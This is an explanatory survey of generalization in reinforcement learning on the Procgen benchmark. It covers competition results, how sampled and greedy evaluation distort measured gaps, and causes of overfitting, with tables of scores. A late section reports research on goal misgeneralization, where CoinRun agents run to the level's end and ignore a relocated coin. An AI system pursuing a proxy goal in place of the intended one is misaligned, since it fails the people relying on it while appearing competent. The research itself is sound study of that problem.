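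At double width, the two designs did almost equally well on the easy training levels, so the design change mainly narrowed the gap between training and unseen levels. In hard mode, where Trumpp and colleagues departed from the original protocol by using 1,000 levels and 100 million steps, the smaller network did better on both training and unseen levels. The gains were largest in games where the view does not follow the player. In these games the same situation can occur anywhere on the screen, and when the researchers shifted the characters by a few pixels, the standard network's choice of action changed much more than the smaller network's. Extra width helps, but some of the standard network's weakness comes from its design.

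### The 2020 competition

Researchers who develop a method on sixteen public games may end up tuning it to those games. The NeurIPS 2020 Procgen competition guarded against this with four games that no participant could see: Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition's design and results.

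Participants submitted training code and could not include trained networks. The organizers ran the code separately on each game, so every agent started from scratch and was tested on the same game it had trained on. The hidden games therefore tested whether a training method worked on games the participants had never seen.

Training was short, at 8 million steps and no more than two hours on one graphics processor. In the final, the organizers ran each of the ten remaining teams' code on all twenty games under two conditions. In one, agents trained on 200 levels of each game, and in the other on unlimited levels. Each agent then played 1,000 randomly drawn levels. A team's score was its average normalized return over the twenty games, taken from the best of three trials. These are the results for five of the ten teams and for the organizers' own PPO baseline:

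| Entry | Main algorithm | 200 levels | Unlimited levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Gamma | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Schapke | P3O | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| three_thirds | Reactor and Soft Actor-Critic | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Baseline | PPO | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

TRI came first both with unlimited training levels and with 200. Its algorithm, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), extends PPO by training the policy and the value function partly in separate phases. The two rankings differed below first place. Schapke's entry, for example, came second with unlimited levels but eighth with 200, so learning fast and generalizing from few levels are to some extent different skills.

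The last column shows roughly how much a team's score fell when its agents had only 200 levels to learn from. It is not a generalization gap, because both scores come from randomly drawn levels. Teams could also enter different code for the two conditions, so differences in code may affect the figure. Still, the baseline lost about as much as the winner, though it scored far lower under both conditions.

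MSRL came second by keeping the basic PPO algorithm but enlarging the network, adding a penalty on large weights and searching carefully for good settings. These changes raised the score with 200 levels from the baseline's 0.20 to 0.53. Nearly every finalist reported large gains from tuning, so a low PPO score in a later paper may reflect an untuned baseline as well as a limit of from-scratch learning. Another finalist, ttom, widened the network and averaged its final feature maps before the large layer. Trumpp and colleagues studied much the same change in detail over four years later.

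### Recent results

Scores published since then cannot be ranked together because papers differ in difficulty mode, number of training steps and, most importantly, whether the number of training levels was limited.

*Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) reports a high score compared with other results from limited levels. Jesson and Jiang used the standard easy protocol of 200 levels and 25 million steps. They started with VSOP, a policy-learning algorithm designed to explore more effectively than PPO. They gave the network the last 16 images instead of one, used filters that span time as well as space, and doubled the number of channels. With these changes, the mean normalized return on unseen levels rose from 0.42 to 0.64.

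PPO did not improve overall when Jesson and Jiang gave it eight images and the same kind of filters, and it got worse in some games. They suspect that PPO gathers experience with too little variety for a more powerful network to exploit, but they did not test this. Even with VSOP, the changes made no difference in Jumper or CaveFlyer and lowered the score in Plunder.

A mean of 0.64 is about a third short of near-best play and only slightly above the 0.61 that TRI reached in 2020 with the same number of levels and a third of the steps. This comparison does not suggest rapid progress, but it is rough because the competition included four other games and counted each team's best trial.

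*Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer result for agents trained on a limited set of levels. Its PPO agents represent game situations in hyperbolic space, a curved space that has more room for branching possibilities than ordinary space. After 25 million steps, their *interquartile mean*, which averages the middle half of the scores, was 0.40 on unseen levels. An agent with ordinary geometry and the same other improvements reached 0.35, so the curved space itself added only 0.05. Both scores are lower than the 0.70 that Jesson and Jiang's best agent reached by the same measure.

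Training on a limited set of levels tests generalization only if the agents are then scored on other levels. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains agents on 200 fixed levels of each game, half easy and half hard, and reports their scores on those same levels. The scores therefore measure only how well the agents learned their training levels.

The best-known result of 2025 came from Dreamer, an agent that learns to predict what will happen in a game and practises on its own predictions. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that in hard mode, with 50 million steps per game, Dreamer outperformed both PPG and Rainbow, an improved version of the DQN algorithm. Dreamer used the same settings for Procgen as for more than 150 tasks of other kinds, so careful tuning to these games does not explain the result. But it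 trained on unlimited levels, so its agents could meet new ones throughout training. The result therefore shows that Dreamer learns quickly from varied levels, but not how well it would perform if trained on only 200 or 500.

The other prominent result of that year was a learning rule found by a computer. People wrote the formula by which PPO adjusts a network. In *disco rl*, the project page for their paper in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe replacing the formula with a second neural network, which began as a random rule. Many agents used the rule at the same time, each learning in its own environment, and the program repeatedly adjusted it so that the agents would score higher.

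Oh and colleagues developed one version of their learning rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then tested it on Procgen, which they had not used in development. They call this a zero-shot evaluation, but the term applies only to the rule, since each Procgen agent still trained from scratch on its game. A later version, Disco103, was developed on Procgen too, so its Procgen results are not a test on unfamiliar games. The team reports that its rules match or outperform leading algorithms on several benchmarks. Their project page does not specify whether the Procgen agents trained on limited or unlimited levels. Without that detail, the results are evidence of how well the rule trains agents, but not of how well those agents' skill carries over to new levels.

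## What a measured gap depends on

Agents can have nearly the same generalization gap in two games without generalizing equally well. In one recent set of experiments, the gap was 1.55 points in Miner and 1.54 in Heist, but on new levels the Miner agents scored five times as much as random play, while the Heist agents did no better than random play.

The figures come from Keshari's September 2026 study of how the way researchers run a test affects the gap they report. A gap is hard to interpret without knowing how the agent picked its actions during the test and what random play would have scored on the same levels.

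### The experiment

Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy-mode levels in each of eight Procgen games. Training lasted 8 million steps, about a third of the standard length. Each game had six agents, three with the IMPALA-CNN and three with a variant that combines image features at several scales. For StarPilot, FruitBot and Heist, Keshari also trained agents for 25 million steps.

After training, each agent played 384 episodes on its training levels and 384 on a set of 100 new ones. Keshari then measured the random floor, the score from random play, on the same selections of levels. This takes minutes and is worth doing on both sets, because random play can also show a gap. In Heist, it scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the new ones, a gap of 0.39 without any learning.

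### Sampled and greedy play

An agent can either sample actions from its policy's probabilities or choose the most probable action. If the probabilities are 40% for left, 35% for right and 25% for down, an agent that *samples* goes left 40% of the time, while a *greedy* agent always goes left. PPO samples during training, so sampling tests the policy that PPO trained, while greedy play tests a different policy derived from it. The two policies are nearly the same if one action has 99% of the probability, but they can differ a lot if the probabilities are spread out.

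Keshari tested every agent both ways. These are the average scores on new levels after 8 million steps, with the gap under sampling in the last column:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy | Gap (sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
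| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

The most striking case is Miner, where sampling scores 5.93 on new levels and random play scores 1.17. Greedy play with the same weights on the same levels scores 0.60, and all six agents did worse than random when played greedily. Greedy play also shrinks the gap from 1.55 to 0.61, because it sharply lowers the score on the training levels too. Judged by the gap alone, the greedy agents would appear to generalize better.

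No correction factor converts between greedy and sampled scores, because either can be higher. In FruitBot, greedy play beat sampling for all six agents. The screen scrolls by itself, so an agent can't get stuck, and a stray button press probably just loses it some fruit.

### Why greedy play can be worse than chance

Keshari's suggested explanation is that a greedy agent can repeat a failing action, whereas random play would eventually find a better one. For example, if the agent's most probable action is to walk into a wall and nothing else on the screen moves, the next image is the same. The network then outputs the same probabilities, and the agent keeps walking into the wall until time runs out.

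Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show the same failure in a cleaner experiment in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They had an agent label pictures of clothing. It could keep guessing until it got the label right, but lost a point for each wrong guess. An agent trained with DQN always gave a given picture the same label, so when its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated the mistake indefinitely. A variant that guessed at random after a first error did just as well on the training pictures and better on new ones.

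For an agent without memory, the best plan in this task is to choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. If one label has an 80% chance and another has 20%, the square roots are in a ratio of 2 to 1, so the agent should pick the first label two thirds of the time. It then makes 0.8 wrong guesses per picture on average. A greedy agent always picks the first label, so it makes no wrong guesses on four pictures out of five but never finishes the fifth. Most Procgen agents also see one image at a time and have no memory, so some randomness can help them on unfamiliar levels. However, it has to be the right amount in the right places, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose ways of adding randomness can fail badly.

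Another possible cause is specific to Procgen, where several of the 15 actions often do the same thing. In Miner, three of them move the character left. If each of these has a probability of 15% and digging down has 25%, greedy play digs down, even though moving left has a total probability of 45%. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. This changed the type of action on 38% of steps in Miner, but the score on new levels stayed below the floor, at 0.47. Split probabilities therefore don't seem to be the main problem, though the test is imprecise because it did not merge actions that are equivalent only in certain situations.

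The duplicate actions also undermine a common check on whether training has finished. Researchers often take high *entropy*, meaning that a policy spreads its probability evenly across actions, as a sign that the agent hasn't settled on what to do. With cut-offs that Keshari chose, this check flagged six of the eight games. Sampled play was clearly above the random floor in four of those six. One of the four was Miner, where about two thirds of the entropy came from actions with identical effects.

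### Heist: a gap with no skill behind it

In Heist, the gem behind the locks is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any, so a score of 3.00 means that the agent reached it in 30% of levels. Keshari's results at both training lengths were:

| Training steps | Action choice | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | Sampled | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| 8 million | Greedy | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
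| 25 million | Sampled | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| 25 million | Greedy | 3.55 | 0.92 | 2.62 |
| None | Random | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |

With sampling, the agents trained for 25 million steps had a gap of 3.94, more than twice that of the agents trained for 8 million. The gap grew because the training score rose, not because generalization got worse. The score on new levels was at chance after both training lengths. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the 25-million-step agents and random play runs from −0.73 to +0.44, so the data do not show any skill on new levels, though a small real skill is possible.

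Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained seven methods on 200 levels of each game for the full 25 million steps. On new Heist levels, all seven scored between 2.5 and 3.5, no better than the 3.5 that Cobbe and colleagues report in the Procgen paper for a network without access to the screen. PPO had a gap of 4.6 points (7.1 on training levels and 2.5 on new ones), while IDAAC, Raileanu and Fergus's own method, had a gap of 1.0 (4.5 and 3.5). IDAAC's gap is smaller mostly because its training score is lower.

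Agents trained on only 200 levels of Heist can still succeed in new ones. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained ten networks to earn reward and one more to visit as many different situations as possible. In a new level, the agent follows the ten when enough of them agree on an action, and otherwise follows the exploring network for a few steps. With PPO, this method scored 9.4 on training levels and 7.4 on new ones. Its gap of 2.0 is twice IDAAC's, but it reaches the gem more than twice as often in new levels, so ranking the two methods by gap would put them in the wrong order.

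### The code audit

Keshari checked whether the choice between sampling and greedy play distorts published gaps. Because researchers may not report this choice in their papers, he read the released code of twelve earlier Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025, including the original benchmark. Eleven of them test agents on unseen levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their *policy-gradient* agents, those that learn action probabilities directly, as PPO does.

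That choice is explicit at the point where the test runs in only two of the eleven, UCB-DrAC (a data augmentation method) and the Impoola code by Trumpp and colleagues. Of the other nine, three rely on a default setting and six reuse the procedure that picks actions during training.

Keshari's audit of eleven projects is fairly reassuring. Sampling actions tests the policy that PPO trained, and Keshari found no project that measured training and test scores by different procedures. The audit covers code rather than published results, and Keshari does not claim that any published number is wrong. But six of the projects report a running average of recent episodes, collected while the agent is still learning, so the figure mixes scores from several versions of the policy.

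Some current work uses greedy testing. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports greedy scores from one episode on each of its 200 training levels, while its training curve shows sampled play. Methods such as DQN learn the value of each action and normally pick the action with the highest value, so greedy play is the trained policy and the problem doesn't arise.

### Comparing published gaps

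Two gaps are comparable only if the agents chose actions in the same way in both tests. Even then, the training and test scores matter more than the difference between them. Kirk and colleagues point out that the gap itself can still matter, because someone who has to use an agent in a new setting may prefer a lower score with a smaller gap, since performance there will be closer to performance in training. That preference is sensible only for agents that score well above the level of random actions.

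Some published pairs of training and test scores don't measure a generalization gap. In Raileanu and Fergus's tables, a method called PLR scores 2.6 on StarPilot's training levels and 27.9 on new ones, but an agent is very unlikely to be ten times better at levels it has never seen. PLR chooses which training levels to replay according to how much the agent can still learn from them, so its training score may come mostly from levels the agent plays badly.

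Small differences between methods also depend on which levels come up in the test. By default, Procgen picks test levels with an unseeded random generator, so testing the same agent twice uses two different selections. Keshari compared the two network designs on three separate selections of new Heist levels. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the designs were equal, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the result was statistically significant depended on the selection.

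The gaps of the two designs differed more reliably, by 1.06 points under sampling. But neither design was distinguishable from random play on new levels, so this difference is little evidence of which one generalizes better.

### How far the criticism reaches

Keshari's agents were weak, with a mean normalized return of 0.19 on new levels after 8 million steps. Their training left out the usual rescaling of rewards and used 16 parallel copies of the game instead of 64. This setup may have held them back, because PPO can stop improving when it collects too little play between updates, as Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) show in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*. The longer runs used 256 copies, so the two rows of sampled Heist scores differ in more than training length.

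The Miner result therefore applies to partly trained agents. With the full 25 million steps, Raileanu and Fergus's PPO agents reached 8.4 on new Miner levels, and it is unknown whether greedy play would still severely lower the scores of agents that good. The Heist result is more reliable because it held at 25 million steps and agrees with other groups' scores. Six agents per game were too few to determine whether BigFish and BossFight were above the floor, and the study covers only one algorithm and half of Procgen's games.

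A random policy's score is a low baseline. Keshari's Dodgeball agents score 1.09, above the random policy's 0.47 but below the 1.5 scored by a network that receives no screen input.

None of this casts much doubt on the large gaps in the original CoinRun experiments. Cobbe and colleagues' IMPALA-CNN agents solved about 80% of new levels after training on 500 levels, but 98.3% after training on unlimited levels. However the agents picked their actions, that alone cannot explain such a large difference, though it could have changed its size, since agents trained on few levels may be less certain in new ones. Luck in the choice of test levels is not a serious concern either, because each score is an average over 50,000 episodes.

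In CoinRun, the gap appeared only in agents that had learned to play their training levels well. Keshari's own agents scored within 0.02 points on training and new levels, but they reached the coin in just 57% of either. Raileanu and Fergus's PPO agents, also trained on 200 levels but for 25 million steps, scored 9.4 on training levels and 8.6 on new ones.

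## Why agents fit their training levels

Researchers have tested four explanations for why agents score higher on training levels than on new ones: agents rely on incidental details of the picture, the value function makes the network recognize individual levels, agents act too confidently in unfamiliar levels, and they explore too little of the training levels. More than one explanation can be true.

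### Incidental details of the image

Much of a game screen is irrelevant to what the player should do next, but if an irrelevant detail changes in step with the agent's progress, the network can use it to choose actions. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) call this *observational overfitting* in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. On the Sonic benchmark, they used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. These included the timer in the corner of the screen, clouds and background textures.

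If a level always plays out the same way, an agent can use the timer to decide when to act. If there is a pit 12 seconds into a level, "jump when the timer shows 12" works as well as "jump when there is a pit ahead", but only in that level. Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, which included the timer. It still reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the reward at which they stopped training ordinary agents.

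They also trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. The mean reward on test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for the Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the IMPALA-CNN, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The improvement is real but small for agents that reach 5,000 in training, so the scoreboard explains only a little of the failure on test levels.

To isolate the effect, Song and colleagues built tasks in which levels differ only in how they look. One part of each observation shows the situation the same way in every level, like the player and monsters in a real game. The other part shows the same situation in a way that depends on the level's seed, like scenery that scrolls past as the player moves. An agent can choose the right action from either part in a familiar level, but only from the first part in a new one.

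A small example shows why training may not separate a general solution from one that works only in the training levels. Suppose the right action is always 2s, where s is a number that describes the situation. The network sees s and c × s, where c depends on the level, and it outputs w₁ × s + w₂ × (c × s). In a training level with c = 1, any weights that add up to 2 give perfect play. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps, raises both weights equally from zero and stops at w₁ = w₂ = 1. In a new level with c = −1, this network outputs s − s = 0 instead of 2s. Training on both levels adds the condition w₁ − w₂ = 2, which leaves only the general solution, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.

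Song and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear control problem, gradient descent cannot remove the part of the solution that depends on level-specific input. In their experiments, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the size of that input. A game image contains thousands of numbers, so an agent needs many more than two training levels to rule out all the coincidences.

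The network's design also affects how easily it memorizes. In another test, Song and colleagues showed networks only the level-specific part, which left nothing general to learn. The Nature-CNN could memorize 30 levels of a control task but not 50. The IMPALA-CNN could memorize 2 but not 5, and a larger IMPALA-CNN could not memorize 2. The networks that generalize best in CoinRun were the worst at memorizing, although they have more weights. But a good design does not make up for a lack of levels. Song and colleagues trained sixteen designs, most of them from image recognition, on 100 CoinRun levels. All sixteen scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on those levels but only 2.5 to 6.5 on new ones.

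The main doubt is how much appearance contributes to the problem in real games. In the artificial tasks, the rules stay the same and the misleading details always occupy the same part of the observation. A new Procgen level also has a new layout, so an agent could ignore every cloud and still fail because it has never practised that arrangement of pits and monsters.

### A value function that recognizes levels

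A PPO agent has to predict how much reward is still to come, and it can often do this better if it recognizes the level. Raileanu and Fergus give the example of two Ninja levels that open with the same situation against different backgrounds. The agent should go right in both, but a PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and training discounts later rewards. With a discount of 1% per step, for instance, the opening screen would have a value of 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one.

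The rest of the level is off screen, so the visible situation does not explain this difference. To predict both values correctly, the network has to tell the levels apart, perhaps by associating a black background with a higher value than a blue one. The policy usually shares most of its layers with the value function, so it also receives what those layers learn about backgrounds and may start to choose actions based on them.

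Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on 200 to 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on new levels, but their value predictions were less accurate. In a single Ninja level, the value predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line, which suggests that the agent had memorized how many steps were left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such pattern. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because training on more levels could improve play and make values harder to predict for separate reasons.

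A more direct test is to separate the two functions. Simply using two networks does not work, because a shared network learns much of how to interpret images from value prediction, and the policy's own training signal is too sparse and noisy to replace it. Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained the policy network to predict the advantage of each action instead of the value. The advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour, so it should depend less on the length of the level.

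The full method, IDAAC, adds a third network that takes the policy network's features for two screens from the same episode and predicts which came first. The policy network is trained to keep these predictions at 50:50. Features that do not reveal the order of the screens cannot reveal how many steps are left in the episode either.

On a scale where PPO scores 100, IDAAC averaged 164 on new levels across Procgen. Without the guessing network it averaged 162, so nearly all the benefit came from separate networks and advantage prediction. In four games, Raileanu and Fergus also tested each of these two changes without the other. A separate value network did not help as much if the policy network still had to predict values, nor did advantage prediction in a shared network.

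IDAAC also scored 132 on the training levels, so part of its success comes from learning the game better in general. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), the algorithm behind the winning entry in the 2020 competition, is harder to reconcile with the explanation because it deliberately trains the policy network to predict values, yet scored 152 on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus also acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical reason why predicting the advantage should help.

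*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) helps to resolve this conflict by measuring how much information a network's features carry about the level and about the value. When PPO had separate policy and value networks, the policy's features carried 20% less information about which level the agent was in than the shared features had, and the value network's features carried 35% more. This is what Raileanu and Fergus's account predicts. But the policy's features also carried 37% more information about values, so such information does not seem to be harmful in itself, as long as the policy does not learn to identify the level.

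Garcin and colleagues also prove a limit on the generalization gap:

gap ≤ √( (2D² / n) × I )

Here n is the number of training levels, I is the information that the policy's features carry about which level is being played, and D is twice the largest possible value. In a game worth at most 10 points, D is 20. If the features identify each of 200 levels perfectly, I is the natural logarithm of 200, about 5.3, and the gap can be as large as 4.6 points. With 10,000 levels, the gap can be at most about 0.9 points, even if the features identify every level perfectly. Actual gaps can be much smaller than these limits.

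Level information can even be useful if only the value function receives it. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* explains why with a simple model in which the same action is best in an easy level and a hard one. An agent that tries three actions equally often averages 0.8 in the easy level and 0.2 in the hard one. A value function that cannot tell the levels apart predicts 0.5 for both. PPO makes an action more likely if it earns more than the prediction:

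| Level | Action | Reward | Compared with shared prediction | Compared with the level's own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Best | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Easy | Middle | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Easy | Worst | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Hard | Best | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Hard | Middle | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Hard | Worst | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

With the shared prediction, training encourages the worst action in the easy level and discourages the best action in the hard level. These errors cancel out on average, and in this model the agent eventually finds the best policy either way. But it learns from one sample at a time, so the errors make its progress slower and less steady.

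The remedy is to give the value function, but not the policy, a number that identifies the level. The study tested agents on their 200 training levels and on 600 unseen levels of each Procgen game. One version raised the average normalized return on unseen levels by 21.2%, and another, whose value function has multiple outputs, raised it by 40.8%. The proposed mechanism involves unstable learning, not memorization, so agents may have done better on new levels mainly because they learned the game better.

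### Too much confidence in unfamiliar levels

An agent could ignore the scenery and still play new levels badly, because a limited number of training levels leaves it unsure how new ones work. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice, it reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better in a new zoo by looking through the windows.

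The map shows where the otters are, so no information is hidden from the robot, but it doesn't know how to read every map. Ghosh and colleagues treat this missing knowledge as if it were hidden information. In their model, each episode takes place in an environment drawn at random from those consistent with the agent's training, and the agent has to act without knowing which one it is in. They call this an *epistemic POMDP*, after the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for decisions with hidden information. If the probabilities of the environments correctly describe what is still uncertain after training, a policy's average score in this model equals its expected score on new levels.

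A small example adapted from one of their proofs shows how this changes the best policy. An agent enters a new level with two levers. Its training is equally consistent with two candidate versions of the level, A and B:

| Action | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull left lever | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Pull right lever | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent without memory should wait, although waiting is not the best action in either version. Ordinary training does not teach it to wait. If A is a training level, the agent practises there until it learns that the left lever is correct, and PPO makes waiting ever less likely. In a new level, the agent then pulls whichever lever seems correct from the picture and loses half a point per pull on average. An agent with memory could do better if the level lasts long enough. Its first pull would also lose half a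 point on average, but it could then use the correct lever and earn 1 point each time.

In the full theory, each candidate is a complete environment with many levels. The example shows only the part of each candidate that the agent is facing.

A policy can also be right nearly all the time and still be a bad choice. Suppose there is only one lever, which gives 1 point in version A and takes away 200 in version B, and the probability of A is 99%. Always pulling the lever is the best policy in 99% of cases, but it loses an average of 1.01 points per pull. An agent that decides at random whether to pull loses only half as much.

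To test the theory, Ghosh and colleagues designed an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on a different random subset of the training levels, and penalizes each policy for straying too far from a combined one. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 100%. If two policies favour left by 90% to 10% and the other two favour right by the same margin, the combined policy chooses each direction half the time. It therefore mostly picks one action where the four agree on it, but randomizes among actions where they disagree.

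After training on 200 levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained policy. LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but not as well as LEEP, so having several policies accounts for only part of LEEP's gain.

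Ghosh and colleagues describe LEEP as a crude approximation, since four policies cannot represent every possibility that the training levels leave open. They also tested it on only four games, all chosen for their large gaps. They prove that the best policy for training levels can be terrible on new levels, but the proof does not show how much of a typical Procgen gap comes from this. Zisselman and colleagues' exploring agent succeeded in Heist, which suggests that overconfidence matters in that game.

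### Too little exploration during training

An agent that has found a good route through a level has little reason to try another. It then learns nothing about the places off that route, although a new level may put it in a similar place. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates this in a task with no images and no neural network. The agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid and keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each square. It always starts in one corner during training and in a different corner in the test, but the goal stays in the same place.

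Jiang and colleagues compared two ways to explore. An *ε-greedy* agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. A *UCB* agent (for "upper confidence bound") chooses the action with the highest total of estimated value and a bonus:

bonus = c × √( ln t / N )

Here t is the number of steps so far, N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that square, and c sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus is larger for actions the agent has tried less often. Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, UCB reliably found the best route. ε-greedy did much worse and varied widely between runs, even at the best setting Jiang and colleagues found, where 90% of moves were random.

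Two methods that explored in simple ways but updated their estimates from a whole episode at once also beat ε-greedy, so exploration was not the only thing that helped. The task is unusually favourable to exploration, because the agent can visit the test corner during training. In Procgen, an agent cannot reach a test level from a training level, so exploration can help only if it leads the agent into situations that resemble those in new levels.

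Jiang and colleagues built EDE for Procgen. It is a relative of DQN that explores where its knowledge is weakest. EDE has five output heads, each of which predicts the range of returns that could follow an action. If all five predict an equal chance of 0 or 10 points, the outcome is uncertain, but more practice will not change that. If some heads predict 2 points and others 8, more practice should bring them into agreement, so EDE adds a bonus for trying that action. Agents did much worse when the bonus covered both kinds of uncertainty.

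The table compares average scores after training on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps:

| Game | PPO: training | PPO: new | IDAAC: training | IDAAC: new | EDE: training | EDE: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 37.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
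| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

EDE did very well in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot but failed to learn Miner at all. Jiang and colleagues tuned it only on BigFish, which may explain some of this unevenness. They note that methods based on action values, like EDE, still struggle in games that require long-term planning, such as Miner and Heist.

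In Dodgeball, EDE may do better than PPO on new levels simply because it learned the game better, since it scored three times as much on the training levels. In Climber and Heist, where EDE also learned the training levels well, the gap between its scores on training and new levels was larger than PPO's. Jiang and colleagues themselves considered whether better learning could explain better scores on new levels. They compared seven earlier algorithms and found that in many Procgen games, those that scored higher in training also scored higher on new levels.

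They also tested whether agents learn poorly because they lack information about which level they are in. Giving a DQN-style agent the level's number did not improve its training. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* reported gains from using the level number, but it gave the number only to the value function, and a separate policy chose the actions. The result also does not contradict Ghosh and colleagues' theory, which is about new levels, where a level number would not help.

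*Explore-Go* (2024) added a phase of pure exploration to training so that the agent had to play from a wider range of situations. For Procgen, this required a second agent that was rewarded for reaching unfamiliar screens and could explore for up to 200 steps. The researchers suspect that this second agent did not work very well, so their Procgen test does not settle whether the approach can help.

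### What agents learn when they do generalize

An agent that plays new levels well has learned something general, but not necessarily what its designers intended. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that learns to run to the end earns the same reward as one that learns to get the coin, however many levels the generator makes.

Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two goals by moving the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. Agents that had trained with the coin at the end of the level generally ignored it and ran to the end. They still dodged the obstacles on the way, so they had kept their skill. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck before it reaches either the coin or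 the end.

The usual generalization gap cannot reveal this problem, because the coin is also at the end of the test levels. Training on more levels of the same kind does not help, but Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often as the training levels became more diverse. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment, then varied the coin's position during training. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level. This fairly small change was enough because running to the end no longer guaranteed the reward.

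Success in such a test doesn't necessarily show that an agent is looking for the coin, because an agent that runs right will often touch it by accident. The follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. With the coin moved, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers thought this small advantage might come just from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also tested a method called ACE, which let an agent keep learning on levels with a moved coin but gave it no information about reward there. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

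Hilton and colleagues grouped the signals in the layers of their CoinRun networks into a small number of features and checked which parts of the screen activated each one. In agents trained on many levels, features often matched objects that matter in the game, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies. In agents trained on few levels, far fewer features were interpretable. The share of interpretable features rose with the number of training levels, as did success on new levels.

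To check that the agent used these features, Hilton and colleagues edited a network so that it no longer responded to buzzsaws. The agent then died on buzzsaws much more often but still avoided the enemies. They propose that interpretable features appear when training levels are diverse enough, since a network that cannot rely on memorized scenery has to detect the objects themselves. They consider this hypothesis far from proven, partly because deciding whether a feature is interpretable takes human judgement. A network can detect coins without its agent pursuing them, so finding a coin feature does not show what the agent will do when the coin is somewhere else.

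## Regularization and data augmentation

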